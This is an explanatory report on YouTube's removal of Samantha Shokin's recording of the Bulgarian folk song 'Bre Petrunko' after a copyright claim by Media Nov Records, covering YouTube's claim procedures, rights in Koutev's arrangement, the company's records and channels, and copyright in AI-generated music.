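# The Media Nov Records copyright claim against Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko"

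## What happened to Samantha Shokin's recording

In October 2026 YouTube took down writer and musician Samantha Shokin's 50-second recording of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" after Media Nov Records, which describes itself as a music distributor, claimed copyright. Shokin had made the recording herself years earlier. She twice filed the formal legal reply YouTube provides for such cases, but YouTube rejected it both times, and Media Nov Records did not answer her emails. The company withdrew the claim only after a journalist got in touch, and the video came back about a day later. Gault (2026) reported the story in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, published by the technology news site 404 Media on 16 November 2026.

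### The terms of the dispute

Copyright law protects compositions and sound recordings separately. A *composition* is the melody, harmony and words of a piece of music, and a *sound recording* is one fixed performance of it. Everyone can therefore be free to sing a song even if someone owns a particular recording of it. Gault treats the song "Bre Petrunko" as being in the *public domain*, meaning that no copyright covers it and anyone may use it. An *arrangement* is a new version of an existing composition, and copyright protects only what the arranger added. Media Nov eventually based part of its case on an arrangement.

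The other terms come from YouTube's procedure. A *removal request* is a legal notice asking YouTube to take down a named video for copyright infringement. According to YouTube's *About copyright removal requests*, it usually comes from the copyright owner or an authorised representative. Whoever sends it is the *claimant*, and the person who posted the video is the *uploader*. If the request appears valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a *copyright strike* on the uploader's channel. An uploader who receives a first strike must complete "Copyright School", a quiz of four multiple-choice questions. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, three strikes put the account and any associated channels at risk of termination, which would also remove all the account's videos.

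A *counter-notification* is the uploader's legal request to have the video restored. Under YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, the uploader must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and provide a full legal name and physical address. YouTube forwards the document to the claimant, who then has ten US business days to produce evidence of legal action. If the claimant produces none, YouTube restores the video.

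*Content ID* is a separate system that compares uploads with files that rights holders have supplied. A match automatically generates a claim, which does not result in a strike. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the claim can block the video, run advertising on it or only track its audience, depending on the rights holder's settings, and the result can differ by country.

Media Nov almost certainly used a removal request against Shokin's video, not Content ID. A Content ID block can also make a video disappear, but Shokin filed counter-notifications, which YouTube accepts only after a removal request has taken effect and a strike is in place. Media Nov also later wrote to withdraw a removal request. Accounts of the case have confused the two systems. Gault writes of a company "abusing YouTube's automated copyright detectors", which sounds like Content ID, and says that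 Media Nov "issued a copyright strike", although YouTube issues strikes. It remains unclear how Media Nov found the video and whether software identified it.

### From SoundCloud to a sample pack

Shokin recorded her version during the pandemic and put it on the audio-sharing site SoundCloud, where it drew little attention. Two years later she posted it on YouTube, where it reached about 125,000 views in four years.

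These intervals of two and four years add up to six, but the line under Gault's headline and TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) both give the recording's age as five. Rounding could explain the difference. If Shokin recorded the song in the first weeks of 2021 and uploaded it in late 2022, the recording would still have been five years old in November 2026 and would have been on YouTube for nearly four years. Or she may have recorded it in 2020, and "five" is approximate. Either date would make the recording older than Media Nov, which corporate records date to 2025.

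The first sign that the recording had spread was an increase in comments under the video "last summer". (Gault was writing in November 2026, so this could mean the summer of 2026 or 2025.) One commenter pointed Shokin to a popular electronic track. She looked it up and heard her own voice about 30 seconds in. The video of that track has more than 4 million views, over thirty times as many as her own. It was one of dozens of songs that had sampled her recording. She told Gault that her first thought was that "someone stole my voice and didn't credit me".

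Shokin talked to a number of DJs and learned that they had bought her voice in a *sample pack*, a set of short recordings for music producers to use in their own tracks. A company named Loopmasters sold the pack under the title "Folk Legends". Shokin had never agreed to the sale, but nothing in her account suggests that the DJs knew this.

Shokin wrote to the distributor, which she describes as "deeply apologetic". By her account, it had been unaware of the problem and immediately granted her royalties on the pack. The apology does not settle who put the recording into "Folk Legends" or on what authority. The royalties come from sales of the pack, not from the tracks that producers made with it. Shokin said she did not love the way it had come about, but she was satisfied. She now knew where her voice was going and was earning something from it.

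The episode gave Shokin a commercial partner who had already accepted, by paying her, that the voice on the recording was hers. It also meant that by October 2026 dozens of other people's tracks contained her voice, and any of them could end up in a company's catalogue. That could have led to a mistaken claim on the original, though nobody has shown that it did.

### The removal and the two refusals

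In October Shokin opened YouTube and found the original recording gone. YouTube had removed it at the request of Media Nov Records.

She did not expect much trouble. The song was in the public domain, and she had a history with a distributor. She also still had the original audio files (IBTimes UK, *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels*, 2026). "If I just explain it to YouTube, they'll understand," she remembered thinking.

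She filed a counter-notification, and after YouTube rejected it she filed another, which YouTube also rejected. In its last denial, YouTube told her it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing and that "we won't be able to honor your request". It advised her to contact the copyright holder. TechSpot reports that she argued the video should stay up or keep its advertising income, but this follows Gault's general description of what uploaders can contest. A counter-notification is only a request for the video's return.

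The wording is odd because YouTube's own instructions list the public domain among the grounds on which an uploader may file. YouTube told Shokin that it could not see a valid reason in what she had filed, but it did not tell her that Media Nov owned the recording or that she had infringed anything. The text of her two documents would show whether she worded them badly or YouTube misread them.

The advice to contact the copyright holder is standard. YouTube's *Tips for copyright removals* tells uploaders that the platform "cannot determine ownership or mediate", and suggests approaching the claimant, who may have made a mistake or be willing to retract. If the song has no owner and the recording is her own, Shokin is the only copyright holder involved, so in practice the advice meant contacting Media Nov. She emailed the company and tried to telephone it, but found that "there doesn't appear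 to be a working phone line". Loopmasters also tried on her behalf, but neither got a reply.

By then she had few ways left to get the video back. A copyright strike expires after 90 days if the uploader has completed Copyright School, but the video stays down. A retraction had to come from a company she could not reach. YouTube allows a new counter-notification after a rejection, so she could have filed a third, but she had no clear explanation of what had been wrong with the second. After that, she would have needed lawyers to recover a 50-second folk song.

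"I can't get in touch with a human being," Shokin told Gault. She said that YouTube and Media Nov were both ignoring her, and that Media Nov's website seemed "entirely AI-generated". Someone at YouTube may still have looked at her case. YouTube says that it reviews removal requests with a mixture of automated systems and trained staff, and a refusal of this kind could have come from either.

### What Media Nov said

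The company responded only after 404 Media contacted it. TechSpot reports the replies in order, and the company's reasons change from one message to the next.

Media Nov's first response went to the journalists. It would investigate the claim, it said, and correct any error.

It then wrote to Shokin, blaming its spam folder for its earlier silence towards both her and Loopmasters. That is possible, since spam filters do catch messages from strangers about copyright. But it does not explain the telephone line, and it would mean that the filter caught messages from two separate correspondents while letting the one from the press through.

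Media Nov also asked Shokin for the original audio files, evidence of the recording session, publication dates and other documents showing that she owned the work. These are reasonable requests in a dispute over who made a recording, but Media Nov made them only after it had told YouTube that the video infringed its rights and YouTube had removed it. This put the burden of proof on Shokin after she had already lost the video.

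In an email to Shokin, the company then mentioned Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. It wrote that the rights in Koutev's composition and arrangement "must be distinguished from the rights in any individual sound recording", and that Media Nov "also holds certain rights relating to the relevant musical content".

Whether Koutev's arrangement could support a claim against Shokin depends on what he added to the traditional song and on what she sang. 404 Media reported that the company had claimed to own the copyright in Shokin's recording, but the email does not make that claim. It distinguishes the composition from the sound recording and says the company's interest is in the "musical content", without naming a work or explaining how the company came to hold rights in it. The audio files and publication dates that Media Nov requested could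 show that Shokin made her recording, but not that the notes she sang were free to use. They would therefore not have settled the complaint if its real ground was Koutev's arrangement.

404 Media asked Media Nov which work in its catalogue had triggered the complaint, but Media Nov did not answer. A recording of Koutev's arrangement would point to a dispute about the composition, a dance track with Shokin's voice in it would point to the sample pack, and something unrelated would suggest an error. Without an answer, it is unclear whether the Koutev email gave the original reason for the claim or one that somebody found later.

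Minutes after asking for proof, Media Nov wrote to Shokin and 404 Media that it was withdrawing its removal request because the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The company did not say that Shokin had proved her point, and it had had almost no time to receive audio files, let alone compare them with anything.

The second half of that is wrong, since the video had roughly 125,000 views. A charitable reading is that Media Nov was looking at figures from after the removal, when nobody could watch the video, or at an internal report on what the claim had brought in, but the company did not explain. Views and revenue have no bearing on who owns a recording, though they may well affect whether a claimant finds it worth pursuing. On its face, the message gave a commercial reason for dropping the matter and did not resolve the legal question.

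Media Nov maintained that it was surrendering no rights and added, "We intend to initiate appropriate legal proceedings regarding the underlying copyright dispute." That sentence leaves out whom the company would sue, in which country and over which work. If YouTube had accepted either of Shokin's counter-notifications, Media Nov would have had ten business days to show that it had taken legal action. YouTube rejected both, so the company had no such deadline for starting the proceedings it announced.

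### The video returns

Shokin's recording was back on YouTube around 24 hours after Media Nov Records withdrew its claim, and because of that withdrawal. YouTube confirmed that it had restored the recording. A YouTube strike can be resolved if it expires, if the claimant retracts the claim, or if the uploader files a successful counter-notification. YouTube doesn't have to decide who was right when a claimant retracts, so the restoration is not a ruling that the song is in the public domain or that Shokin owns her recording. As far as is publicly known, the two rejections of her counter-notifications have not been corrected.

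The sequence of events also suggests that a reporter's enquiry prompted Media Nov to act. Shokin had the same files, distributor and song in October as in November, and only the enquiry was new. Media Nov could conceivably have found her emails in its spam folder eventually and reached the same decision, but the promise to investigate, the demand for evidence and the withdrawal all came after 404 Media contacted the company.

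No report of a lawsuit by Media Nov or Shokin had appeared by early December 2026, and press coverage of the case stopped after 17 November. On 4 December, YouTube announced new rules for music. According to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), the company will exclude fully AI-generated music from the pool of subscription money that pays human artists, though such music can still earn advertising income. This could reduce what a channel full of AI-generated tracks earns. YouTube is also introducing a tool that detects AI imitations of artists' singing voices, so that the artists can ask for their removal. That tool addresses a different problem from Shokin's, since the voice in the dance tracks was her own and the video that YouTube took down was the original.

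## Who can own a version of a folk song

By bringing up Philip Koutev, Media Nov moved the dispute from Shokin's recording to the music she was singing. The name "Bre Petrunko" can refer to four things: the traditional song, which nobody owns; Koutev's arrangement of it for choir; choirs' recordings of that arrangement; and Shokin's own recording. Owning one gives no rights in the others. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of rights in music, in which publishers or composers hold the rights in compositions and record labels hold those in recordings.

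### The song before Koutev

"Bre Petrunko" comes from Šopluk, a region in the west of Bulgaria, and its title means "Hey, Petrunka!" In the lyrics, the singers look everywhere for a dance and find none until they reach a village that has three. A girl named Petrunka leads the first. A wild young man joins the head of the line beside her, tears her bouquet with his forehead and muddies her slippers. *Bre Petrunko* (Houston, 2018) gives these lyrics for folk dancers and cites a songbook of selected Koutev songs that marked his ensemble's fifteenth anniversary.

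The ensemble began in 1951, so the songbook should date from about 1966. It shows what Koutev's singers performed, not necessarily what villagers sang before him. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) calls the song nineteenth-century, but cites only Gault's article for this, not an early transcription.

Bulgaria's copyright act, the *Закон за авторското право и сродните му права* (1993), excludes works of folklore from copyright, so if the song is traditional, its exact age hardly matters there. US law has no such exclusion, but the result is much the same because copyright belongs first to a work's author. When a song has passed from singer to singer and nobody knows who made it, nobody could have held the right or sold it.

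The word "traditional" on a record sleeve can be wrong, though. The American group the Pennywhistlers recorded both "Bre Petrunko" and "Vido, Vido, Byala Vido", another song from Koutev's repertoire. The Penn Libraries catalogue lists an M. Kouteva as author and composer of "Vido", presumably Maria Kouteva, Koutev's wife and co-founder of the ensemble. For "Bre Petrunko", it lists no author or composer, only Koutev as arranger. ChoirPlace's *Bre Petrunko/ Бре, Петрунко* (2014), the listing for a Bulgarian choir's performance in London, also credits Koutev as arranger and gives the composer as "Trad". These credits agree with each other, though they are not legal rulings, and Media Nov has not named a composer for the tune.

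### What Koutev added, and for how long it is protected

Koutev (1903–1982) was a trained composer who turned village songs into concert music. According to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNR, he was the first to arrange these single-voice songs for a choir in several parts, and he kept the authentic melody. If so, his contribution to a song like "Bre Petrunko" was the vocal parts that harmonize with the melody. He may also have changed the rhythm, the order of the verses or the ending.

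Bulgaria's copyright act expressly protects arrangements of folklore. In the United States, an arranger owns only the additions (17 U.S.C. 103(b)), and those additions must be original enough to protect. In *Woods v. Bourne* (1995), a US appeals court refused to treat a piano version of a popular song as a new work because it contained only the sort of changes any competent musician would make. Setting a single melody for a choir in several parts would normally be original enough.

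In the European Union, copyright in a composition or arrangement lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, counted from the end of the year of death. Koutev died on 27 November 1982, so protection for whatever he added ends on 31 December 2052.

An arrangement first published in Bulgaria before 1975 had no US protection, because the two countries had no copyright treaty in force until then. In 1996 the United States restored copyright in many foreign works that had lacked it for this reason, if they were still in copyright at home (17 U.S.C. 104A). Koutev had been dead for only thirteen years, so his arrangement should have qualified, unless the score was also published in the United States within thirty days of its first publication in Bulgaria.

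A restored work gets the term it would have had if it had never lost protection. For music published before 1978, that is 95 years from publication, so the date of Koutev's version matters. TechSpot gives the year as 1963, when the American label Monitor also released an album by his ensemble, according to the music database MusicBrainz. The reissue, Smithsonian Folkways' *Koutev Bulgarian National Ensemble* (2001), includes a 69-second "Bre Petrunko", and its library record gives the original date as "[1963?]". So 1963 may be the year of the album, and the arrangement may be some years older.

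The 95-year US term probably runs from the first printed score rather than from 1963, which would give the end of 2058. Under 17 U.S.C. 303(b), selling a record before 1978 did not count as publishing the music on it. If the first printed score was in the anniversary songbook of about 1966, protection lasts until the end of 2061. A score printed as early as 1951 would be protected until the end of 2046. If no score was published before 1978, the term is instead Koutev's life plus 70 years, as in Europe.

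None of these dates has passed, so Media Nov was right to treat a Koutev arrangement as something a person can still own in 2026. Calling "Bre Petrunko" a public-domain song does not refute the company's argument.

### Recordings protect sounds

The Monitor album also carries separate rights in the recording itself, which belong to the recording's owner. In the EU these generally last for 70 years from publication, as Arnórsson and colleagues explain. The term used to be 50 years, and the longer one applies only to recordings that were still protected on 1 November 2013. If the ensemble's "Bre Petrunko" first came out in 1963, it qualified by two months and is protected until the end of 2033. If a Bulgarian label had already issued it in 1962, European protection ended at the end of 2012. Under US rules for recordings made before 15 February 1972, a recording from 1963 loses protection at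 the end of 2058 or in February 2067, depending on where it first appeared and whether the 1996 law restored its copyright.

MusicBrainz lists an undated "Bre Petrounko" by Koutev's ensemble that is five seconds longer than the one on the Monitor album. It could be the same performance with a different timing, or a separate recording with a different owner.

It makes no difference to Shokin who owns these recordings. Under 17 U.S.C. 114(b), the right in a recording does not extend to "an independent fixation of other sounds", meaning a fresh performance, even if the new sounds imitate the old ones. Shokin could have imitated the singing on the Monitor album exactly, and her own recording would still not have infringed the recording rights in that album. European law gives record producers rights in their own recordings and likewise leaves other singers free to make new ones. Shokin would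 have infringed those rights only if she had used part of someone else's recording in hers, and no one has publicly accused her of that.

Shokin likewise would have owned the copyright in her recording from the moment she made it, because she sang and recorded it herself. She would not have needed to register it or put a notice on it. Arnórsson and colleagues give the copyright term for US recordings as 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, which fits the typical label release, where a company counts as the author. But copyright in a recording that one person makes for herself lasts for her lifetime plus 70 years.

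Shokin's right in her recording covers the particular sounds she captured. She can object if someone uploads the recording or samples her voice in a dance track without permission, but she cannot stop another singer from recording "Bre Petrunko", even one who closely copies her phrasing. If she added harmonies or other musical material she made up, she may also have a limited copyright in her arrangement, alongside whatever rights Koutev's successors own in his.

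### Testing the Koutev claim

Media Nov could hold "certain rights" in the musical content, as it states, and still have no case against Shokin. If it distributes a choir's recording of Koutev's arrangement, for example, its rights would cover that recording but would not cover a new performance. Similarly, a client who made an electronic remix owns what he added to the song, but Shokin cannot have copied anything he added after she made her recording.

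Media Nov's claim requires rights in Koutev's arrangement itself, and those rights started with Koutev. Someone fairly clearly still owns them. Musicanet's *Polegnala e Todora*, a catalogue entry for the score of another of his arrangements, lists the melody as anonymous and credits the copyright to "Philip Koutev (Rechtsnachfolge)", German for legal succession. The credit for "Bre Petrunko" would probably look the same. The entry does not identify the successors, who need not be family members. Koutev directed a state ensemble, so the ensemble or the state might have had some claim to what he wrote for it.

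The successors, whoever they are, would have had to transfer the rights to Media Nov or authorise it to enforce them, either directly or through a publisher or a collecting society, which licenses music on behalf of many composers. A non-exclusive licence to distribute Koutev's music would let Media Nov put it online, but would not by itself entitle the company to have other people's versions removed, because the licence would not make Media Nov the owner of the rights or the owner's representative.

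Another business, Vox Bulgarica, sells Koutev's arrangement of "Bre, Petrunko" in *Voices of the Plain Volume 2*, a $29.95 anthology of 21 choral pieces. Selling the score doesn't mean Vox Bulgarica owns the arrangement, and Media Nov could still have a separate deal for online use. But the publisher would be an obvious place to ask who licenses the piece.

Media Nov was founded on 10 October 2025, according to Novaknown, so it cannot have made Shokin's recording. It could still have a claim to Koutev's version, because rights can be transferred and owners can engage a new distributor to manage music from the 1960s. Any contract in the company's own name should date from October 2025 or later, unless it took over an agreement from an older business. A single signed document could establish such a claim, but Media Nov has not published one.

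Even with a valid contract, Media Nov would need to show that Shokin used something Koutev had added. If BNR's general description holds for this song, Koutev did not change the melody, so singing only the melody would not use any of his work, even if she had learned it from his score. If she layered her voice to reproduce his harmonies, she would have used protected material, even though she made every sound on the recording herself. Gault does not say whether the recording contains one vocal line or several.

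The company could still be right if Shokin had unknowingly copied something Koutev wrote. BNR also reports that people now mistake dozens of his pieces for original folklore. A singer who learned "Bre Petrunko" from a choir record could pick up a bit of melody that Koutev had invented, or a line he had changed, and believe it was centuries old. That belief would not be a defence, because US copyright infringement does not require intent. The printed words do vary slightly. The first line in the Penn Libraries catalogue contains the word "mori", which is absent from the songbook text that Houston uses. But such variation is common in folk songs and is no reason to think that Koutev wrote either line.

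Much of the evidence for a comparison is available, since the score is on sale and the video is back on YouTube. A musicologist would mark everything that Shokin's version shares with Koutev's, then remove whatever also appears in versions from before Koutev, because only the remaining material could infringe. Finding an older version, such as a collector's transcription or a field recording of a village singer, is harder. Without one, it is difficult to prove which details of the melody are traditional. In court that would mostly be a problem for Media Nov, because a claimant has to prove that the defendant copied protected material.

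Even then, Shokin might not have needed to ask the company for permission. Arnórsson and colleagues note that European collecting societies typically have licensing agreements with YouTube. If such a society manages Koutev's work, YouTube may already have a licence that includes cover versions. His successors would then normally be paid, and the recording would stay up. Nobody has said publicly whether such a licence exists.

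The argument is legally possible, but Media Nov has not shown that Shokin's recording follows Koutev's score or that his successors signed their rights over to the company. The claim would fail without both, so a solo performance of the traditional melody would defeat it even if Media Nov owned the rights to the score.

### What the buyers of "Folk Legends" got

The sample pack raises a separate ownership question. The DJs who bought it paid for the right to use Shokin's voice, but the seller could not grant that right at the time because Shokin had not agreed to the sale. A company cannot license a recording without the owner's authority, even if it honestly believes it has that authority. The DJs therefore did not have Shokin's permission, though they had a contract with the seller and perhaps a complaint against it.

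The royalty agreement with Loopmasters probably changed this for later buyers and may also have covered earlier ones, but its terms are not public. Royalties alone would not have made Loopmasters the owner of the recording, because 17 U.S.C. 204 requires a signed document to transfer copyright ownership. An exclusive licence counts as such a transfer, but a non-exclusive one needs no signature. If Shokin only allowed Loopmasters to keep selling the sample for a share of the income, she is still the owner and can keep her own recording online. If she signed an exclusive licence, Loopmasters might hold some of the rights, but the licence would not give any to Media Nov.

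Sample packs normally come with a non-exclusive licence. The buyer may use the sounds in new tracks and sell those tracks, usually without paying anything further, but may not resell the sounds on their own. Hundreds of producers can buy the same few seconds of singing on the same terms. A DJ who puts a beat and a bass line under Shokin's voice may own the beat, the bass line and the way he combined them with the sample, but he does not own the recording of her voice and cannot stop other producers from using it under the same licence.

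This limits the rights a distributor can receive from him. If one of these dance tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, the company could have had a valid contract for a track that contained the same voice as Shokin's video. It could have acted against someone who uploaded the DJ's finished track without permission. But the contract would have given Media Nov no more rights than the DJ had, and he had no right to remove the recording he had sampled.

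## Media Nov Records and its 500 channels

Media Nov never told 404 Media which work prompted its complaint, so the best clues to what it might own are its website, corporate records and YouTube channels. These suggest that the company is about a year old, has two shareholders, sells copyright enforcement to musicians and runs channels of repetitive electronic music. They don't show whose music it is or how the company makes money.

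### What the company sells

Media Nov calls itself a "distribution company" that works with artists to release their music on digital platforms, which is an ordinary business. According to YouTube's *Music Aggregators*, a distributor prepares the information that goes with a track, delivers the files to streaming services and reports the earnings to the artist. Some also help with licensing and marketing.

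Gault noticed that much of Media Nov's website is about rights management. The company advertises automated removal requests, Content ID management and "AI-powered content recognition", and promises that its "advanced AI identifies your music across platforms". According to Novaknown, the company does not explain on its website who checks what the AI finds.

A sales page is weak evidence of what a company does. Media Nov may have its own recognition software, rent someone else's, or have very little at all. Novaknown writes that the company's automated tool "went after" Shokin, but this is an inference from the advertising. An employee could have found her video in a search and filled in YouTube's form by hand.

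Alfred Steiner, an artist and copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that he pictured the company as a small, understaffed business that uses a lot of tools, probably including AI, to find tracks its clients supposedly own, and then files removal requests automatically. He thought it was probably taking down far more than it had the right to. Steiner made clear that he was guessing about the company from the outside.

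### A company from 1996 or 2025

Media Nov dates its history to 1996 on its website. Novaknown reports that the company was incorporated in Ireland on 10 October 2025, and links to Solocheck, a commercial site with information on Irish companies. The link gives the company's full name as Media Nov Records Limited and its number as 799235.

That number gives a rough check on the date, because Ireland's Companies Registration Office issues numbers more or less in order. The office's official bulletin, CRO Gazette's *New Companies Registered Between 05-Nov-2025 and 11-Nov-2025* (2025), starts at number 800850, so Media Nov should be older than the companies on that list. Two Business Barometer profiles of unrelated companies narrow the range. *Keenova Therapeutics Limited* (2025) dates number 797283 to 12 September, and *Lumosphere Limited* (2025) dates number 799698 to 22 October. If the office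 issued the numbers in between at a steady pace, it reached 799235 around 14 October, which fits the reported date well but cannot confirm the exact day.

Novaknown concludes that Media Nov invented its earlier history. The incorporation date alone does not prove that, since people can trade for decades before they form a limited company, and an older business abroad could have set up the Irish one. But a business that dated back to 1996 should have old releases, contracts or at least a former name to show. Media Nov would have had good reason to mention them when a reporter asked how it came to hold rights in music from the 1960s.

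Both shareholders gave addresses in Turkey. The registered office is in Dublin, in a former church converted into offices, and at least 2,882 other companies use the same address. Such an address usually belongs to a firm that forms companies and handles their post, which is legal and common. Irish law requires a registered office in Ireland but does not require anyone to work there, so the address is weak evidence of where Media Nov's staff are. The website lists a Los Angeles telephone number, which was busy every time 404 Media called.

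Someone who gets no answer by email or telephone can still use the Dublin address to serve legal documents, because anyone can serve an Irish company by post at its registered office.

The company's finances are likely to stay private for some time. An Irish company's first annual return, due six months after incorporation, does not have to include accounts, so Media Nov's first accounts should be due in 2027. If it qualifies as a small company, it can leave out the profit and loss account.

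### The channels

The figure of 500 channels comes from Media Nov. 404 Media examined only four of them. According to Novaknown's summary, each had hundreds of videos in which electronic beats loop over AI-generated pictures. The same material recurred across the channels, and many videos had fewer than 100 views.

Nobody has explained how 404 Media chose the four channels. They may have been the easiest to find, so they may not represent the rest. If 404 Media had picked them at random, finding the same pattern on all four would suggest, with 95% confidence, that at least 47% of the 500 channels follow it. If the true share were lower, a random draw would produce four out of four less than 5% of the time.

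Five hundred channels is not unusual for a music distributor. Kontor New Media's *Multi-channel network for Music Entertainment*, a sales page from another distributor, advertises more than 800 channels with over 1.5 billion views a month. Music Business Worldwide's *OneRPM* credits the distributor ONErpm with more than 5,000 channels and over 8 billion monthly views. Those figures average roughly 1.9 million monthly views per channel for Kontor and 1.6 million for ONErpm. A Media Nov channel with 300 videos and 100 views on each would have had 30,000 views in total. The comparison is a little unfair, since a few hits can account for most of a large network's views and some of Media Nov's videos may have had far more than 100. Still, Media Nov's audience looks tiny for the number of channels.

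It is unclear from the press accounts whether Media Nov owns the channels it runs or manages them for clients. Companies that manage many channels are known as multi-channel networks. YouTube distinguishes a network's "owned and operated" channels, which belong to its own business, from "affiliate" channels, which can belong to clients who get help with advertising, rights or promotion. If most of Media Nov's channels are affiliates, the repetitive videos could be its clients' work, but if the company owns the channels, it probably produces or commissions the videos itself.

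### Whether the music is AI-generated

Headlines on the case call Media Nov an "AI content mill" and an "AI music company", but the evidence for AI-generated pictures is better than the evidence for AI-generated music. TechSpot reports "AI imagery and repetitive electronic music" on the channels, and Novaknown describes looping beats over AI-generated pictures. Neither article reports a test of the audio or an admission by the company that it uses a music generator.

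Repetition is weak evidence that the music is AI-generated. Producers have built tracks from loops for decades, and sample packs like "Folk Legends" make this faster. One person with a few packs and ordinary music software could fill a channel with hundreds of similar tracks. But music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a finished track in about a minute, and somebody who already generates all the pictures has an obvious reason to generate the music too.

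So AI-generated music is plausible here but unproven. Detection software could give a better answer, at least for unedited tracks from a well-known generator. For tracks that were edited or mixed with other sounds, the producer's project files would be stronger evidence because they would show where each part came from.

### How such a business can make money

The first possible source is advertising on the company's own videos, though nobody has shown that Media Nov's channels carry any. YouTube normally lets a channel share in advertising income once it has 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of public viewing within a year. The imaginary channel with 30,000 views would reach only 1,500 hours if each viewer stayed for three minutes. Even if it qualified and earned an assumed $2 per thousand views, it would have made $60, and 500 such channels would have made $30,000. Joining a multi-channel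 network does not exempt a channel from YouTube's requirements, because each channel must still pass a review and follow the rules on making money.

A distributor can also send the same tracks to Spotify, Deezer and other streaming services and collect royalties. Media Nov advertises this service, but its streaming figures are not public. A small audience brings in even less on Spotify, which pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past twelve months.

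Fraud can make a catalogue of cheap tracks profitable even if nobody listens to it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, he spread billions of plays across them so that no single song would look suspicious, and he collected more than $10 million in royalties. There is no public evidence that Media Nov has done anything similar, and videos with fewer than 100 views don't look like they were played by bots.

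Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. They drew only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer now labels such tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. These figures cover one streaming service and may not hold for YouTube, but they suggest that most AI-generated music has very few real listeners.

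Claims on other people's videos are a third source of income. Identity Music's *YouTube Content ID*, another distributor's sales page, promotes Content ID as a way to collect royalties from users' videos without manually claiming each use. A track with no audience on its own channel can therefore earn money if someone uses it in a popular video. This also creates an incentive to claim too much, since a mistaken claim on a popular video can pay more than a correct one on an obscure video.

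Media Nov advertises Content ID management, but no public record shows that it has earned money this way. The action against Shokin could not have earned advertising revenue directly, because a removed video shows no ads. A removal request makes more commercial sense as a service to a client who wants a competing version taken down.

Finally, clients may pay the company. YouTube's guide to distributors describes two usual arrangements, a flat fee or a percentage of the royalties. With a flat fee, Media Nov could make money even from musicians whose tracks earn nothing. This is the best-supported source of income because the company offers services it could charge for, but the evidence comes from its own advertising. Its prices and number of paying clients are unknown.

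### YouTube's rules on repetitive content

YouTube allows AI-generated videos and channels that few people watch. Its main rule against mass production limits which channels can earn money. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and spelled out that this includes mass-produced material. The policy covers videos that look as if they came from a template, with little or no variation, and videos that someone could easily reproduce at scale. YouTube considers the channel as a whole, and a channel that breaks the rule can lose its share of advertising income, though its videos can stay up.

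A series may use the same introduction or style of picture in every video, as long as the substance of each video differs. For a music channel, that would mean the tracks have to be really different pieces. Hundreds of similar loops over similar pictures seem close to the main thing the policy prohibits, whether a person or an AI system made them.

YouTube's spam policy also applies to channels that earn nothing, and violations can lead to removal. It prohibits posting content excessively or repetitively. The repeated uploads that 404 Media found could fall under this rule, although there may be legitimate reasons to upload a recording more than once, for example on an artist's channel and in a label's compilation. YouTube has not announced any action against Media Nov's channels under either policy.

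The rules YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 exclude fully AI-generated music from the pool of subscription money. Their effect on Media Nov depends on whether its music is fully AI-generated, which is still unknown. If only the pictures are AI-generated, the exclusion should not apply.

These policies don't determine who may file a copyright claim. A company could own some of the music in its videos even if it lost all its advertising income for posting repetitive ones, and having varied, popular channels wouldn't show that it owned any.

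### Copyright in AI-generated music

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought after the US Copyright Office refused to register a picture whose only listed author was his AI system. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, leaving the ruling in place. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute when working with AI, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the system made the picture on its own.

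The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, concluded that, with the technology then available, writing prompts is not enough to make someone the author of the output. A prompt conveys what the user wants, but the system determines how the result expresses it, and the same prompt can produce very different results. Generating many results and choosing the best one does not change this. The Office had already refused to register a picture for which the artist Jason Allen had entered at least 624 prompts, unless he excluded the AI-generated parts. He challenged the refusal in court.

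On this view, someone who types "slow deep house with a Balkan feel" and uploads the result has no US copyright in the melody or the recording. The generator's terms of service may give the user whatever rights exist in the output, but a contract between the company and the user cannot create a copyright that binds everyone else.

If a musician writes the lyrics or supplies her own melody for an AI-assisted track, she keeps the copyright in whatever remains recognisable of her work in the result. She can also own changes she makes afterwards, such as a new bass line, or a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated sections, though looping a single AI-generated phrase for an hour would probably not count as creative. As with Koutev's choral version of a folk song, the copyright covers only what the person added, so the musician has no claim if somebody copies just an AI-generated drum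 loop from the track.

Media Nov is an Irish company, and Irish law may be more generous. Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author, and protection lasts for 70 years after the work first lawfully becomes available to the public. It is doubtful whether this helps with AI-generated music, because EU courts expect a copyright work to reflect its author's own creative choices. The separate European right in sound recordings does not require creativity, so a record producer might have a right in an AI-generated recording even if nobody owned the composition.

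Applicants for US copyright registration must disclose AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work, and an examiner can refuse to register that material. A company can send YouTube a removal request without a registration, so it could base the request on a fully AI-generated track that the Copyright Office has never examined.

If the work behind the claim on Shokin's video was such a track, Media Nov probably had no US copyright in it. The producer of a dance track that sampled her voice, however, could own the parts he added, and recognition software would most likely have matched the voice.

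## How software matches a recording to a claimant's catalogue

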